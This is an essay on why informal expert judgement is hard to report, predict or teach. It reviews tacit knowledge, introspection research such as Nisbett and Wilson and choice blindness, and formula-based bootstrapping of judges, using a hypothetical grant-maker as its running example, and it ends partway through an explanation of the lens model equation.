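# Expert judgement as a black box, and why informal decision-making is hard to transfer

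## What informal judgement is and three ways it can be opaque

Informal judgement means weighing considerations in one's head to reach a decision or an estimate, without a written rule that determines the answer. Doctors rely on it to make diagnoses, as do forecasters, investors, editors and research funders in their own work. Many of them are good at it, but many cannot explain how they do it, which makes it hard for others to check their reasoning or learn to do the same. Philosophers have debated this kind of knowledge since the 1940s. Over much the same period, psychologists have compared informal judgement with formulas and tried to infer how it works from people's decisions.

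Suppose a grant-maker at a research foundation rates proposals from 1 to 10. She tells applicants who ask that the idea matters most and the team comes second, and she believes this. A colleague then analyses her last two hundred ratings to see how much they rose with a better idea and how much with a better team. He finds that she weighed the team three times as heavily as the idea, which surprises her. Neither of them knows yet whether the grants were good.

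An explicit model, the alternative to what she does, is a stated rule, formula or chain of steps that another person could apply and get the same answer. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two by how a judge combines data. The clinical method uses "informal contemplation", sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method uses a formal procedure such as an equation. Both methods can use the same data. A psychiatrist who reads a page of test scores and then makes up her mind is judging informally, even though the scores are numerical, and a clerk who adds up interviewers' impressions by a fixed formula is applying an explicit model.

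Intuition is a narrower kind of judgement, one that arrives without steps its holder can report. Much informal judgement is not intuitive; the grant-maker may spend an hour writing out pros and cons. People may also claim intuition when they have not used it, so *Attributions to intuition in the venture founding process* (2009) distinguishes an entrepreneur's saying that she went with her gut from her having done so. Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Some writers define it more strongly. The entry *Tacit Knowledge* on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, defines it as knowledge that verbal or written instruction cannot properly transmit, such as the ability to assess a startup. This definition assumes that pupils cannot properly learn the knowledge through instruction, which is better left as an open question.

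### Reading weights off past decisions

The colleague uses policy capturing, which means fitting a formula to a judge's past decisions to infer how much each cue counted. A cue is any piece of information the judge may use. The two cues here are the quality of the idea and the quality of the team, both of which outside reviewers have scored from 1 to 10. The colleague compares proposals whose teams scored alike but whose ideas differed, and finds that her rating went up by about a fifth of a point for each extra point of idea quality. Among proposals with similar idea scores, it went up by three-fifths of a point for each extra point of team quality. Real proposals seldom pair off so neatly, so in practice he would estimate both effects by fitting a formula to all two hundred at once. Her inferred weights for idea and team are in the ratio one to three, and he can use them to make a fair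 guess at her next rating before she has read the proposal.

This doesn't tell him how she thinks, because a formula can match her ratings without any of its steps corresponding to a step in her reasoning. She could also reasonably reply that she meant a bad idea rules out a proposal whoever is on the team, and that hardly any bad ideas reached her. The effect of one cue can also depend on others. In *A non-additive decision-aid for venture capitalists' investment decisions* (2005), a policy-capturing experiment with people who invest in young companies, the effect of a venture's leadership experience depended on its other resources and on how favourable its environment was, so no single weight for "the team" would have described those investors.

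Researchers who want to know how investors choose have often asked them. *How do venture capitalists make decisions*, for example, surveys almost nine hundred. Zacharakis and Meyer (1998), in *A lack of insight*, object that most studies of the subject rely on accounts given after the fact, and so assume that investors can accurately describe their own decision processes. This assumption ignores what Mitchell (2012), who worked with chief executives, calls "decision incongruence", the gap between the rationale a person conveys to others and the one that informs her actual decisions. The grant-maker's gap is wide because we constructed the example that way, and experiments are needed to measure how wide the gap is for real decision-makers.

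### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the classic statement that people know more than they can tell. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts with a cyclist, who can keep her balance without being able to say how, or while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. He argues that skilled people rely on their awareness of particulars to attend to something else. A batsman relies on his awareness of the bat while he watches the ball, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Recognising a face or a disease works the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but a medical student cannot use the list until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. For Polanyi, tacit knowledge can be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling his body but cannot state the principles that keep him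 upright, whereas subjects in one experiment learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. Polanyi thought analysis could still help with training, because motion studies can pick out some of the movements in a skill, but the pupil must still discover how to coordinate them.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had also made a related point, by a different argument. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and gives the example of a wit who can make good jokes and spot bad ones but has no recipe for either. He was arguing against the belief that to act intelligently is first to consider a suitable rule and then to carry it out. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, he argued, so it would need an earlier act of considering to guide it, and so on without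 end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts a reply by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who say that the regress starts only if considering a rule is always an intentional act, and that a driver who brakes at a red light need not intentionally contemplate that it is red. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, provided one grasps this in a practical form (a proviso that critics find obscure). The dispute is still open, but it matters little for the grant-maker, since defenders of either view can accept that she acts on knowledge she has never put into words.

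### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Real grant-makers have run into the same difficulty. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he tried to describe how he makes decisions. Sequence thinking breaks a decision into a chain of questions, takes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from many perspectives and weighs their recommendations against one another.

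Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that funds basic research meant to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by the vaccines and halves the figure twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for doubts about the organisation. For the space research, she multiplies her guess at how much the money shifts the odds by her guess at how many lives the outcome is worth. She then cuts the result by 95% for speculation, a further 75% for organisational doubts, 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines and another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate for space research, compared with a quarter of the estimate for vaccines. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times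 larger, as it is in Karnofsky's example.

A cluster thinker with the same facts counts the vaccine calculation as a major point for the vaccines because it looks fairly solid. The space calculation favours space, but she trusts it little and so gives it little weight, however large the result. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour the vaccines, and she trusts those more, so she chooses the vaccines. She limits the weight of each perspective according to its robustness, which is roughly the odds that the view would stay the same if she learned more. She gives a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

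Cluster thinking is not the same as gut feeling. Both donors calculate expected value (how good each outcome would be, multiplied by how likely it is) and consider the same factors, but they combine those factors differently. Karnofsky points out that sequence thinking also relies on intuition, because someone has to guess what colonising space would be worth.

He concedes that cluster thinking is "hard to describe and model explicitly". The reason he gives is that many of his rules of thumb, which have the form "actions like this one don't turn out well", come partly from experiences that he finds difficult to introspect on and even harder to share. He has also noticed that an intelligent cluster thinker, when asked for her reasons, sometimes gives a single unconvincing one. He suspects that she is weighing many perspectives, cannot list them, and gives one that carries a fair amount of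 weight. The grant-maker's "the idea matters most" could be an answer of that kind.

Karnofsky still prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, largely because a single error can ruin a chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, has defended signing up for cryonics, the freezing of one's body after death in the hope of revival, with ten propositions that he rates at 50 to 80% likely each. If one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000, or if he has overlooked an eleventh, the calculation is completely off. An error in one of several perspectives does less harm. Karnofsky also thinks that successful prediction systems work more like a cluster, because they combine several models and do not let a deviant one dominate. He also imagines a drunk person with a persuasive argument for jumping from a height. Adjusting the argument while drunk will not help much, but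 a fixed limit on how much any strange argument can influence a decision would. He does want sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion, where it helps that other people can see the assumptions, and he believes it is in shorter supply than cluster thinking.

Readers challenged Karnofsky in the comments. Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who has already given a space charity top marks for potential impact, so learning that the universe is 10<sup>22</sup> times larger than she thought does not change her choice. He conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often but fails where the stakes are highest, which could make its average result worse. Karnofsky disagreed, and both argued from thought experiments rather than a record of decisions. Helen Toner objected that a person who weighs many unlisted perspectives looks very much like a person who is rationalising and who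 replaces each argument she loses with another. Karnofsky answered that the two are often hard to tell apart and that he makes the mistake in both directions. Nick Beckstead had the same worry about himself, because with ten arguments for a view he could lose one and fall back on the other nine. Rationalisation seems the harder problem to answer, because someone who cannot list her considerations cannot easily check that she had them before she reached her conclusion.

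### Opaque to the holder, the observer or the learner

A judgement can be opaque in three ways. It is opaque to its holder when she cannot report the process behind it, to an observer when he cannot predict the output, and to a learner when he cannot acquire the skill. People often infer from an expert's inability to explain herself that nobody could predict her judgements or learn to make them, but neither conclusion follows.

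*The Concept of Mind* describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they reject. He cannot say what makes a move correct, but his judgement is opaque only to him. A spectator who knows the rules can predict which moves he will avoid and which he will protest at, and another child could learn the game from him in the same way. The grant-maker's judgement is also predictable, since her colleague's formula can be used to predict her ratings. But the formula doesn't show whether a trainee could learn to judge teams as she does by sitting beside her.

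A poker player might decide whether to bluff by glancing at her watch, bluffing if the second hand is in the first quarter of the dial. She could state her rule in full and teach it in a minute. But even opponents who knew the rule couldn't predict her next bluff without seeing the watch, only that she would bluff about a quarter of the time. Most human judges are unpredictable for more ordinary reasons. The clinician in *Man vs Model of Man* codes the facts of each case reliably but still "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or illness affects his verdict. Such variation, unrelated to the facts of the case, is called noise.

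Opacity to the learner can also stand alone. A man who multiplies eight-digit numbers in his head may be able to describe every step, and anyone with a pocket calculator can predict his answer, but very few pupils will ever manage it, because the hard part is holding on to the digits. Something similar happens with judgement. Clausewitz's principles of strategy are in print, and as Ryle remarks, a soldier does not become a shrewd general by endorsing them. Polanyi gives a general reason: an instruction leaves a gap for the pupil to bridge by his own effort, and if he succeeds he has discovered something his teacher could not tell him. (Neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on examples, differ again, since an engineer can copy one exactly without understanding how it reaches its answers.)

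None of these three kinds of opacity determines whether a judgement is accurate. An astrologer who works from a printed table can report her method, a client with the same table can predict her verdicts, and an apprentice can learn the trade in a week, but the verdicts are still worthless. A doctor's sense that a patient is about to get worse may be opaque in all three ways and still be correct. To find out whether judgements are accurate, someone has to compare them with what happened. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled such comparisons from studies of human health and behaviour. They found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average, with a substantial advantage in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. This is some evidence against informal judgement in general, but little evidence about the foundation's own grant-maker,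 whose ratings nobody has yet compared with what the grants produced.

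## What people can report about how they decided

When the grant-maker tells applicants that the idea matters most, she is describing her own mind, and she can be wrong. She may have introspective access to her judgement, meaning that she can observe how she reached it and report that. Or she may be guessing from what grant-makers usually care about, as a colleague could. She can't easily tell which she is doing, because a good guess about oneself can feel like a memory.

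Most of the debate goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who in *Telling More Than We Can Know* reviewed earlier experiments, added several small ones of their own and drew three conclusions:

1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a response that involved inference, such as a judgement or a choice. Sometimes they cannot even report that the stimulus was there, that they responded to it, or that any inference took place. Whatever introspective access they have is too weak to make their reports generally correct or reliable.
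2. When people report such an effect, they may not be consulting a memory of the process. They may instead apply a theory they already hold about what causes what, and name the stimulus if it seems a plausible cause.
3. These reports are sometimes correct, but direct introspective awareness is not the reason even then. The person's theory happened to fit the case.

The claim about correct reports is the hardest to support, because people would also report correctly if they had introspective access to how they decided. Yet it is stated without qualification, while the claims about error and about theories are qualified with "often" and "may".

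### Stockings and cords

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence choices through the smell of the garments. They suspect that people carried over a shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing.

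Their main evidence on problem-solving is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the subject had to tie them together. The room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Subjects easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most subjects could not find it by themselves. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past. They typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

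Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also showed some subjects a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, before he gave them the real one. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part, which makes even the reports that did mention the moving cord look doubtful.

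Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations for their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong about themselves. (Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's reports.) Studies chosen this way can show that such errors happen, but they provide little evidence of how common the errors are in ordinary decisions.

### The comparison with outside observers

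Nisbett and Wilson argue that people aren't looking inward even when they report an influence correctly. To support this, they compare people's reports with the guesses of outsiders. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she would be. They then said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that a person was attractive would affect their liking for her.

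The readers' reports about intelligence correlated 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no match. The observers' guesses correlated 0.98. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. Readers and observers agreed closely with each other throughout, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the good result on intelligence to our culture having clear rules about what should count as a sign of it, which anyone can state.

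Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People often misreport what influenced them, even seconds afterwards.
2. Outsiders who know only a description of the situation give much the same answers, and are right and wrong in the same places.
3. People with a private view of the process would be more accurate than outsiders.
4. Shared theories about what causes what would explain why both groups answer alike.
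5. Therefore reports about one's own judgement, including the correct ones, come from such theories.

The evidence of misreporting is good, but it concerns groups more than individuals. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. So about half of the students who gave the target word after a cue would have given it anyway, and one who said he chose Tide because it is the best-known detergent could have been right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some other factor may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated. The stocking study is less open to this objection. The pairs of stockings were identical, so none had a better knit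 or a sheerer weave, the kind of reason that Nisbett and Wilson think seems plausible to people.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies subjects access to the information. The shopper sees the stockings in one arrangement and chooses once. To learn whether position influenced her, she would need to know what she would have chosen in a different arrangement, and nobody can observe that by introspection. The experimenters know about the effect only because they watched 52 people. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a related criticism of how others have used the stocking case. It argues that the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding, but that sceptics have tested people on the psychological causes of that process. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning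 and with looking back.

This is a fair defence of introspection, but it leaves out much of what people want from a report. A shopper could be right that she looked along the row, hesitated and settled on the last pair, and still have no idea why that pair appealed to her. The grant-maker's applicants want to know what would have raised their rating. That is a question about causes, which is the sort of question the shoppers got wrong.

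The comparison with observers rests on little data. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the experimenters could not know what had influenced any particular reader. They compared average reports with average effects instead, and each correlation used only five pairs of averages. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 from so few pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. Averaging also removes whatever readers knew about their own peculiarities, where private knowledge would help most. Smith and Miller say that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and report clear evidence that readers had access to their own mental processes.

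Subjects and outside observers can be equally accurate without relying on the same source of information. One person may look at a watch and another at the sun, and both may say that it is noon. John Adair and Barry Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue that tests of Nisbett and Wilson's hypothesis are confounded when they treat the similarity between observers' and subjects' reports as evidence. Observers might also answer by imagining themselves in the subject's place and noticing how they would react, in which case they too would be relying on a kind of introspection.

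Smith and Miller's most serious objection is that no result could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position. Nisbett and Wilson do offer a test, since they say that awareness requires a report more accurate than an informed observer's. But they also say that a person could be more accurate than observers without access to her own mental processes, because she may know how she has reacted in the past, belong to a subculture with its own theories, or remember what she was attending to and intending. If one of these can explain every case in which a person is more accurate, the test cannot count against their position. The 1977 evidence establishes that people miss some real influences on their judgements and report others that had no effect, but not that their correct reports come from applying a theory that happens to be right.

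### When to ask

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) focuses on when and how the researcher asks people to report their thinking. In Ericsson and Simon's account, short-term memory holds the information a person is attending to, and someone who thinks aloud can put that information into words as it passes. She can say verbal information directly, such as the digits in a sum, but she has to translate an image into words first. Neither should change how she thinks, because she is already attending to the information.

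Other instructions demand more than recall. A driver told to call out every traffic hazard must keep checking what she sees against the definition of a hazard. A person asked for her motives may have none stored in memory, in which case she has to infer one. Ericsson and Simon attribute the inaccurate reports in earlier research to requests of this kind, which ask for information that people never attended to. A stocking's position in a row would be an example.

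Reports are less reliable when people give them after a delay or in answer to a general question. After many trials, people remember little about any one of them, and if asked "How did you do these tasks?", they may put together a general account from whatever they can recall. Ericsson and Simon give the case of a person who has solved a problem and is asked whether she used subgoals. A bare "yes" is weak evidence, because she could say it without recalling how she solved the problem. If she immediately names specific subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, it is harder to explain her answer without assuming that she remembers them.

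On this account, the applicants have picked a bad way to question the grant-maker, because they ask a general question about two hundred decisions long after she made them. They would learn more if she thought aloud while reading a single proposal. Even then she might say less than a beginner would, because, as Ericsson and Simon note, a process that a person repeats tends to become automatic and to leave fewer intermediate steps to report. This can make it hard to learn a skill by listening to its best practitioners.

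Ericsson and Simon disagree with Nisbett and Wilson less than they seem to. Both pairs of psychologists expect people to report poorly on influences they didn't notice. Ericsson and Simon are more hopeful about influences people did notice, provided someone asks in time. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate, and that finding out would require interrupting people in the middle of the process or coaching them to pay attention to it.

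### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why a person made a judgement or acted as they did. It is hard to detect in healthy people because their accounts are usually plausible and nobody knows the true one. A research group at Lund University in Sweden addressed this problem by asking people to explain a choice they did not make, a method it calls choice blindness.

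*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes two experiments in which participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. In the 2005 experiment, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, counting remarks made both at the time and in interviews afterwards. In the later experiment, 80 people each judged 15 pairs, with four seconds for each choice. Each person explained six choices, three of which involved a swap, and participants detected 27.5% of the swaps.

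The reasons they gave for the reversed choices sounded normal. One person praised the woman's big eyes and shapely mouth, and another said she looked kind and reminded them of a good friend. In the 2005 experiment, independent raters compared explanations of real and reversed choices without knowing which were which, and found no difference in emotion, specificity or certainty. For the later experiment, Johansson and colleagues compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of undetected reversals. They counted kinds of words and compared vocabulary patterns statistically, and found very few differences.

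These participants had never chosen the face they were explaining, so they could not have been reporting their reasons for choosing it. A fluent, detailed and confident explanation therefore does not prove that the speaker has introspected. The result does not show whether explanations of real choices were also invented, because a true account and a false one can use the same words. "She has nice eyes" may have been the actual reason when the participant had chosen the face, and a description of the photograph in hand when they had not. The choices were also quick and inconsequential, and some participants may have had hardly any preference to remember. A grant-maker who had spent a week on a proposal and rejected it would be more likely to object on finding it among the winners.

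### Weights people can report

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether people know their own weights, and its results are much more favourable to introspection. It reports five studies with 1,144 American participants in all. In three of the studies, people made a hundred choices, each between two options, which were imaginary rental homes in two studies and real films in the third. At the end of the film study, participants watched the trailer of a film they had chosen. A table showed how each option scored on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the amount of traffic nearby. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

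Morris and colleagues then fitted formulas to each person's choices. The fullest formula multiplies an option's score on each attribute by the weight the person gives that attribute, then adds the results. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 1. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2 values A at 0.695 and B at 0.575, so she tends to take A. Someone who counts both attributes equally gets 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so she tends to take B. From such differences across a hundred choices, researchers can tell which method a person is using.

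Equal counting is one of three shortcuts that the researchers allowed for. People may also decide based on a single attribute, or look only at which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible strategies, including the full weighing. Only 40% of participants used the full weighing, though studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did.

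After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done. In two further studies, observers watched all hundred choices of one earlier participant and then answered the same questions about that person. Unlike the people who had made the choices, the observers earned more money the closer their answers came to the fitted formula.

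| Choices | Average correlation of own reports with fitted weights | Same for observers | Reported own strategy fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | no observers | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 | 47% |

Random guessing would have produced a fully correct strategy one time in six. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes their weights easy to report. But with those people left out, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists' average guess for strategies, 36%, was accurate, but they expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the weights. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty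 were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. Experience with renting homes or choosing films made no difference. Scores on questionnaires about how much insight people think they have made no difference either, so a judge's confidence in her self-knowledge is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The participants clearly passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, even though the observers they were compared with knew more than those in 1977, who had only a description to go on. It is less clear how they did it. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most likely explanation, but they admit that people might have relied on memories of similar choices or on theories about themselves. They looked for signs of this and found none, as observers who resembled the chooser in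 characteristics such as age and race did no better than others. Participants may also have remembered a deliberate decision, such as deciding after ten homes to go by size. Nisbett and Wilson would call that private knowledge of an intention, not observation of a mental process. Such a memory would be just as useful to an applicant who wants to know what she cares about.

The result doesn't contradict the stocking study either. Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes they had seen listed in a table a hundred times. Nisbett and Wilson asked about position, which people don't think of as a feature of a stocking. A person can know that she cared twice as much about size as about traffic and still be unaware that she favours whatever is on the right. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two, using subtle visual cues to shift people's choices and testing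 whether people can report the shift.

Expert judgement differs from these tasks in ways that probably make it harder to report. A forecaster has to find the relevant facts herself instead of reading them from a table with nine labelled rows. She may also be influenced by things she has no name for, such as a tone of voice or the absence of something she expected. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people have less conscious access to attributes presented less explicitly. Their participants were also expressing preferences. Someone who prefers large homes can adopt that as a policy and follow it, whereas a forecaster is trying to match facts outside her control and may have picked up her habits from thousands of cases without ever adopting a policy.

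### Doctors, brokers and students

Research on professionals is older and less favourable. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers assessed shares from figures such as growth potential and earnings. The researchers inferred each judge's weights by policy capturing and compared them with the weights the judge reported. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that all the studies that allowed this comparison found "serious discrepancies", but Nisbett and Wilson were struck that nearly all of them also found some correspondence.

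Their explanation is that professionals learn in training how much each factor should count. A clinician knows that a high score on the schizophrenia scale is a reason to suspect severe illness, and she could say so before seeing any patients in the study. They therefore recommend that researchers also ask for the weights beforehand, or ask what weights the average colleague uses. If a stockbroker's description of a colleague's weights predicts his own decisions as well as his description of his own weights does, he has shown only that he remembers his training. The same control would be useful at the foundation. Grant-makers often say "the idea matters most", and if the grant-maker would say it of every colleague too, applicants learn little about her from it.

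Asking people to state their weights may also be an unnecessarily hard test. A person might recognise her policy even if she couldn't put numbers on it, as people recognise faces they couldn't describe. Reilly and Doherty tested this with accounting students, who picked out their own policies far more often than chance would allow, and Harries and colleagues tried the same kind of task with doctors. Recognition calls for the same caution as description, because a student who remembers some of her decisions could work out which policy fits them, as an observer could.

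Whichever test researchers use, they have to trust the fitted formula. Tim Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a mismatch between reported and fitted weights may mean that the formula describes the judge wrongly. The researcher has to recover one model from the decisions and another from what the person says, and an error in either looks like poor self-knowledge. Chance error alone can make good self-knowledge look poor. Suppose a doctor knows her weights perfectly but has judged few cases and finds the questionnaire awkward, so that repeating either measurement would give results correlated at only 0.7 with the first. Her reported and fitted weights will then correlate at about 0.7 on average, and her insight will seem imperfect.

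If a formula has the wrong form, more data won't correct the errors this causes. For example, if the grant-maker rejects every proposal with a bad idea, her own account is better than one from a formula that only adds up weights. Morris and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by allowing for several strategies and testing their method on simulated choosers whose weights they knew. The method found the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. They still assumed that nobody changed strategy halfway and that no attribute's effect depended on another. Where those assumptions fail, they argue, the errors probably make people look less accurate than they are. The older findings on clinicians and brokers may therefore underestimate how well professionals know themselves, but nobody can work out by how much without the original decisions.

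### What the grant-maker can and cannot say

Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows a great deal about what is in her mind, including what she is attending to and feeling, and that she knows her opinions and plans better than an observer does. She can know the products of her thinking even when she has no access to the process. They mention an acquaintance who was sure he knew how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This was a real step, but it didn't explain how he had recalled his uncle's surname.

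The grant-maker can therefore say what rating she gave and how sure she felt. If someone asks while she is reading, she can also say what she noticed, such as a gap in the budget or a resemblance to a project that failed. She may be able to rank features roughly by how much weight she gave them, most plausibly when every proposal sets those features out under a heading, but her colleague should still check the ranking against her ratings. She cannot say why that failed project came to mind, or whether a proposal's place in the pile raised its rating.

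She may also be wrong about which of her opinions came first. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly, and half saw him behave coldly and rigidly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the warm one found them attractive and most of the others found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. A grant-maker could likewise think well of an idea because she likes the team, and then sincerely tell applicants that she had based her decision on the idea. Her colleague would not discover this by asking her, but he could by sending her the same idea under two different sets of names.

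## Copying a judge with a formula

The grant-maker's colleague could go further and let his formula rate the next round of proposals in her place. He built it from her ratings and the reviewers' scores, without any information about how the grants turned out, so any knowledge in its weights comes from her. Even so, psychologists have repeatedly found since the early 1960s that a formula fitted to an expert's judgements predicts outcomes a little better than the expert does. They call this substitution bootstrapping, because the expert seems to lift herself by her own bootstraps.

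### Matching the ratings without matching the thinking

The colleague's formula is a linear regression. It adds a fixed number to the two weighted scores, and a computer chooses that number and the weights to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. The weights he found are 0.2 for the idea and 0.6 for the team. If the fixed number is 1, a proposal that scores 8 for its idea and 5 for its team gets a predicted rating of 1 + 1.6 + 3 = 5.6. If she gave it 7, the other 1.4 points are a residual, the part of her rating that the formula misses. She may have been in a good mood that morning or noticed something valuable that the reviewers did not score.

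Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, borrowed a word from mineralogy to describe how such a formula relates to the judge. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. A regression is "paramorphic" because it likewise describes the judge's answers correctly without showing how the judge reached them. Hoffman argued that even a perfect fit wouldn't show this, because different calculations can have identical results. Adding two positive numbers X and Y gives the same answer as taking the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, so nobody could tell from the answers which calculation a judge had done.

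A weighted sum can also closely match a rule that combines cues in some other way. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which the value of an ellipse depended on its size, shape and shade, multiplied together in pairs. Adding the three cues with equal weight gave values that correlated 0.97 with the true ones. Sums work this well when increasing a cue always moves the value in the same direction, whatever the other cues are. So a weighted sum that fits the grant-maker's ratings well isn't evidence that she reaches them by adding.

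One of Hoffman's cases shows how hard it is to improve on a weighted sum. A counselling psychologist explained at length how he judged people's sociability from eight test scores, including pairs of scores that he counted only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a formula from this description, and its results correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgements, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he acknowledged that his evidence came from one person. The psychologist may also have used the patterns he described, and Hoffman's formula may have represented them poorly.

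Residuals are easier to interpret if the judge rates the same cases twice. Hoffman asked judges to estimate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and then again several days later. One judge's ratings correlated 0.95 with the best weighted sum, which was as high as the judge's own inconsistency allowed, so the residuals were essentially noise. For another judge, about 18% of the variation was still unexplained after Hoffman allowed for inconsistency, so that judge was doing something regular that a weighted sum could not express.

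### The lens model equation

Whether the copy or the original is more accurate depends on what the residuals contain. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out the condition from the lens model equation. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured cues as a lens between a judge and the fact she is judging. The equation is:

r = G · R<sub>e</sub> · R<sub>s</sub> + C · √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) · √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

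- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes.
- R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the outcomes and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. It measures how well anyone could predict the outcomes by adding up these cues.
- R<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge. It equals 1 if a weighted sum reproduces her ratings exactly.
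- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if her weights serve about as well as the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, meaning the part of the outcomes that the best sum misses and the part of her ratings that her model misses.

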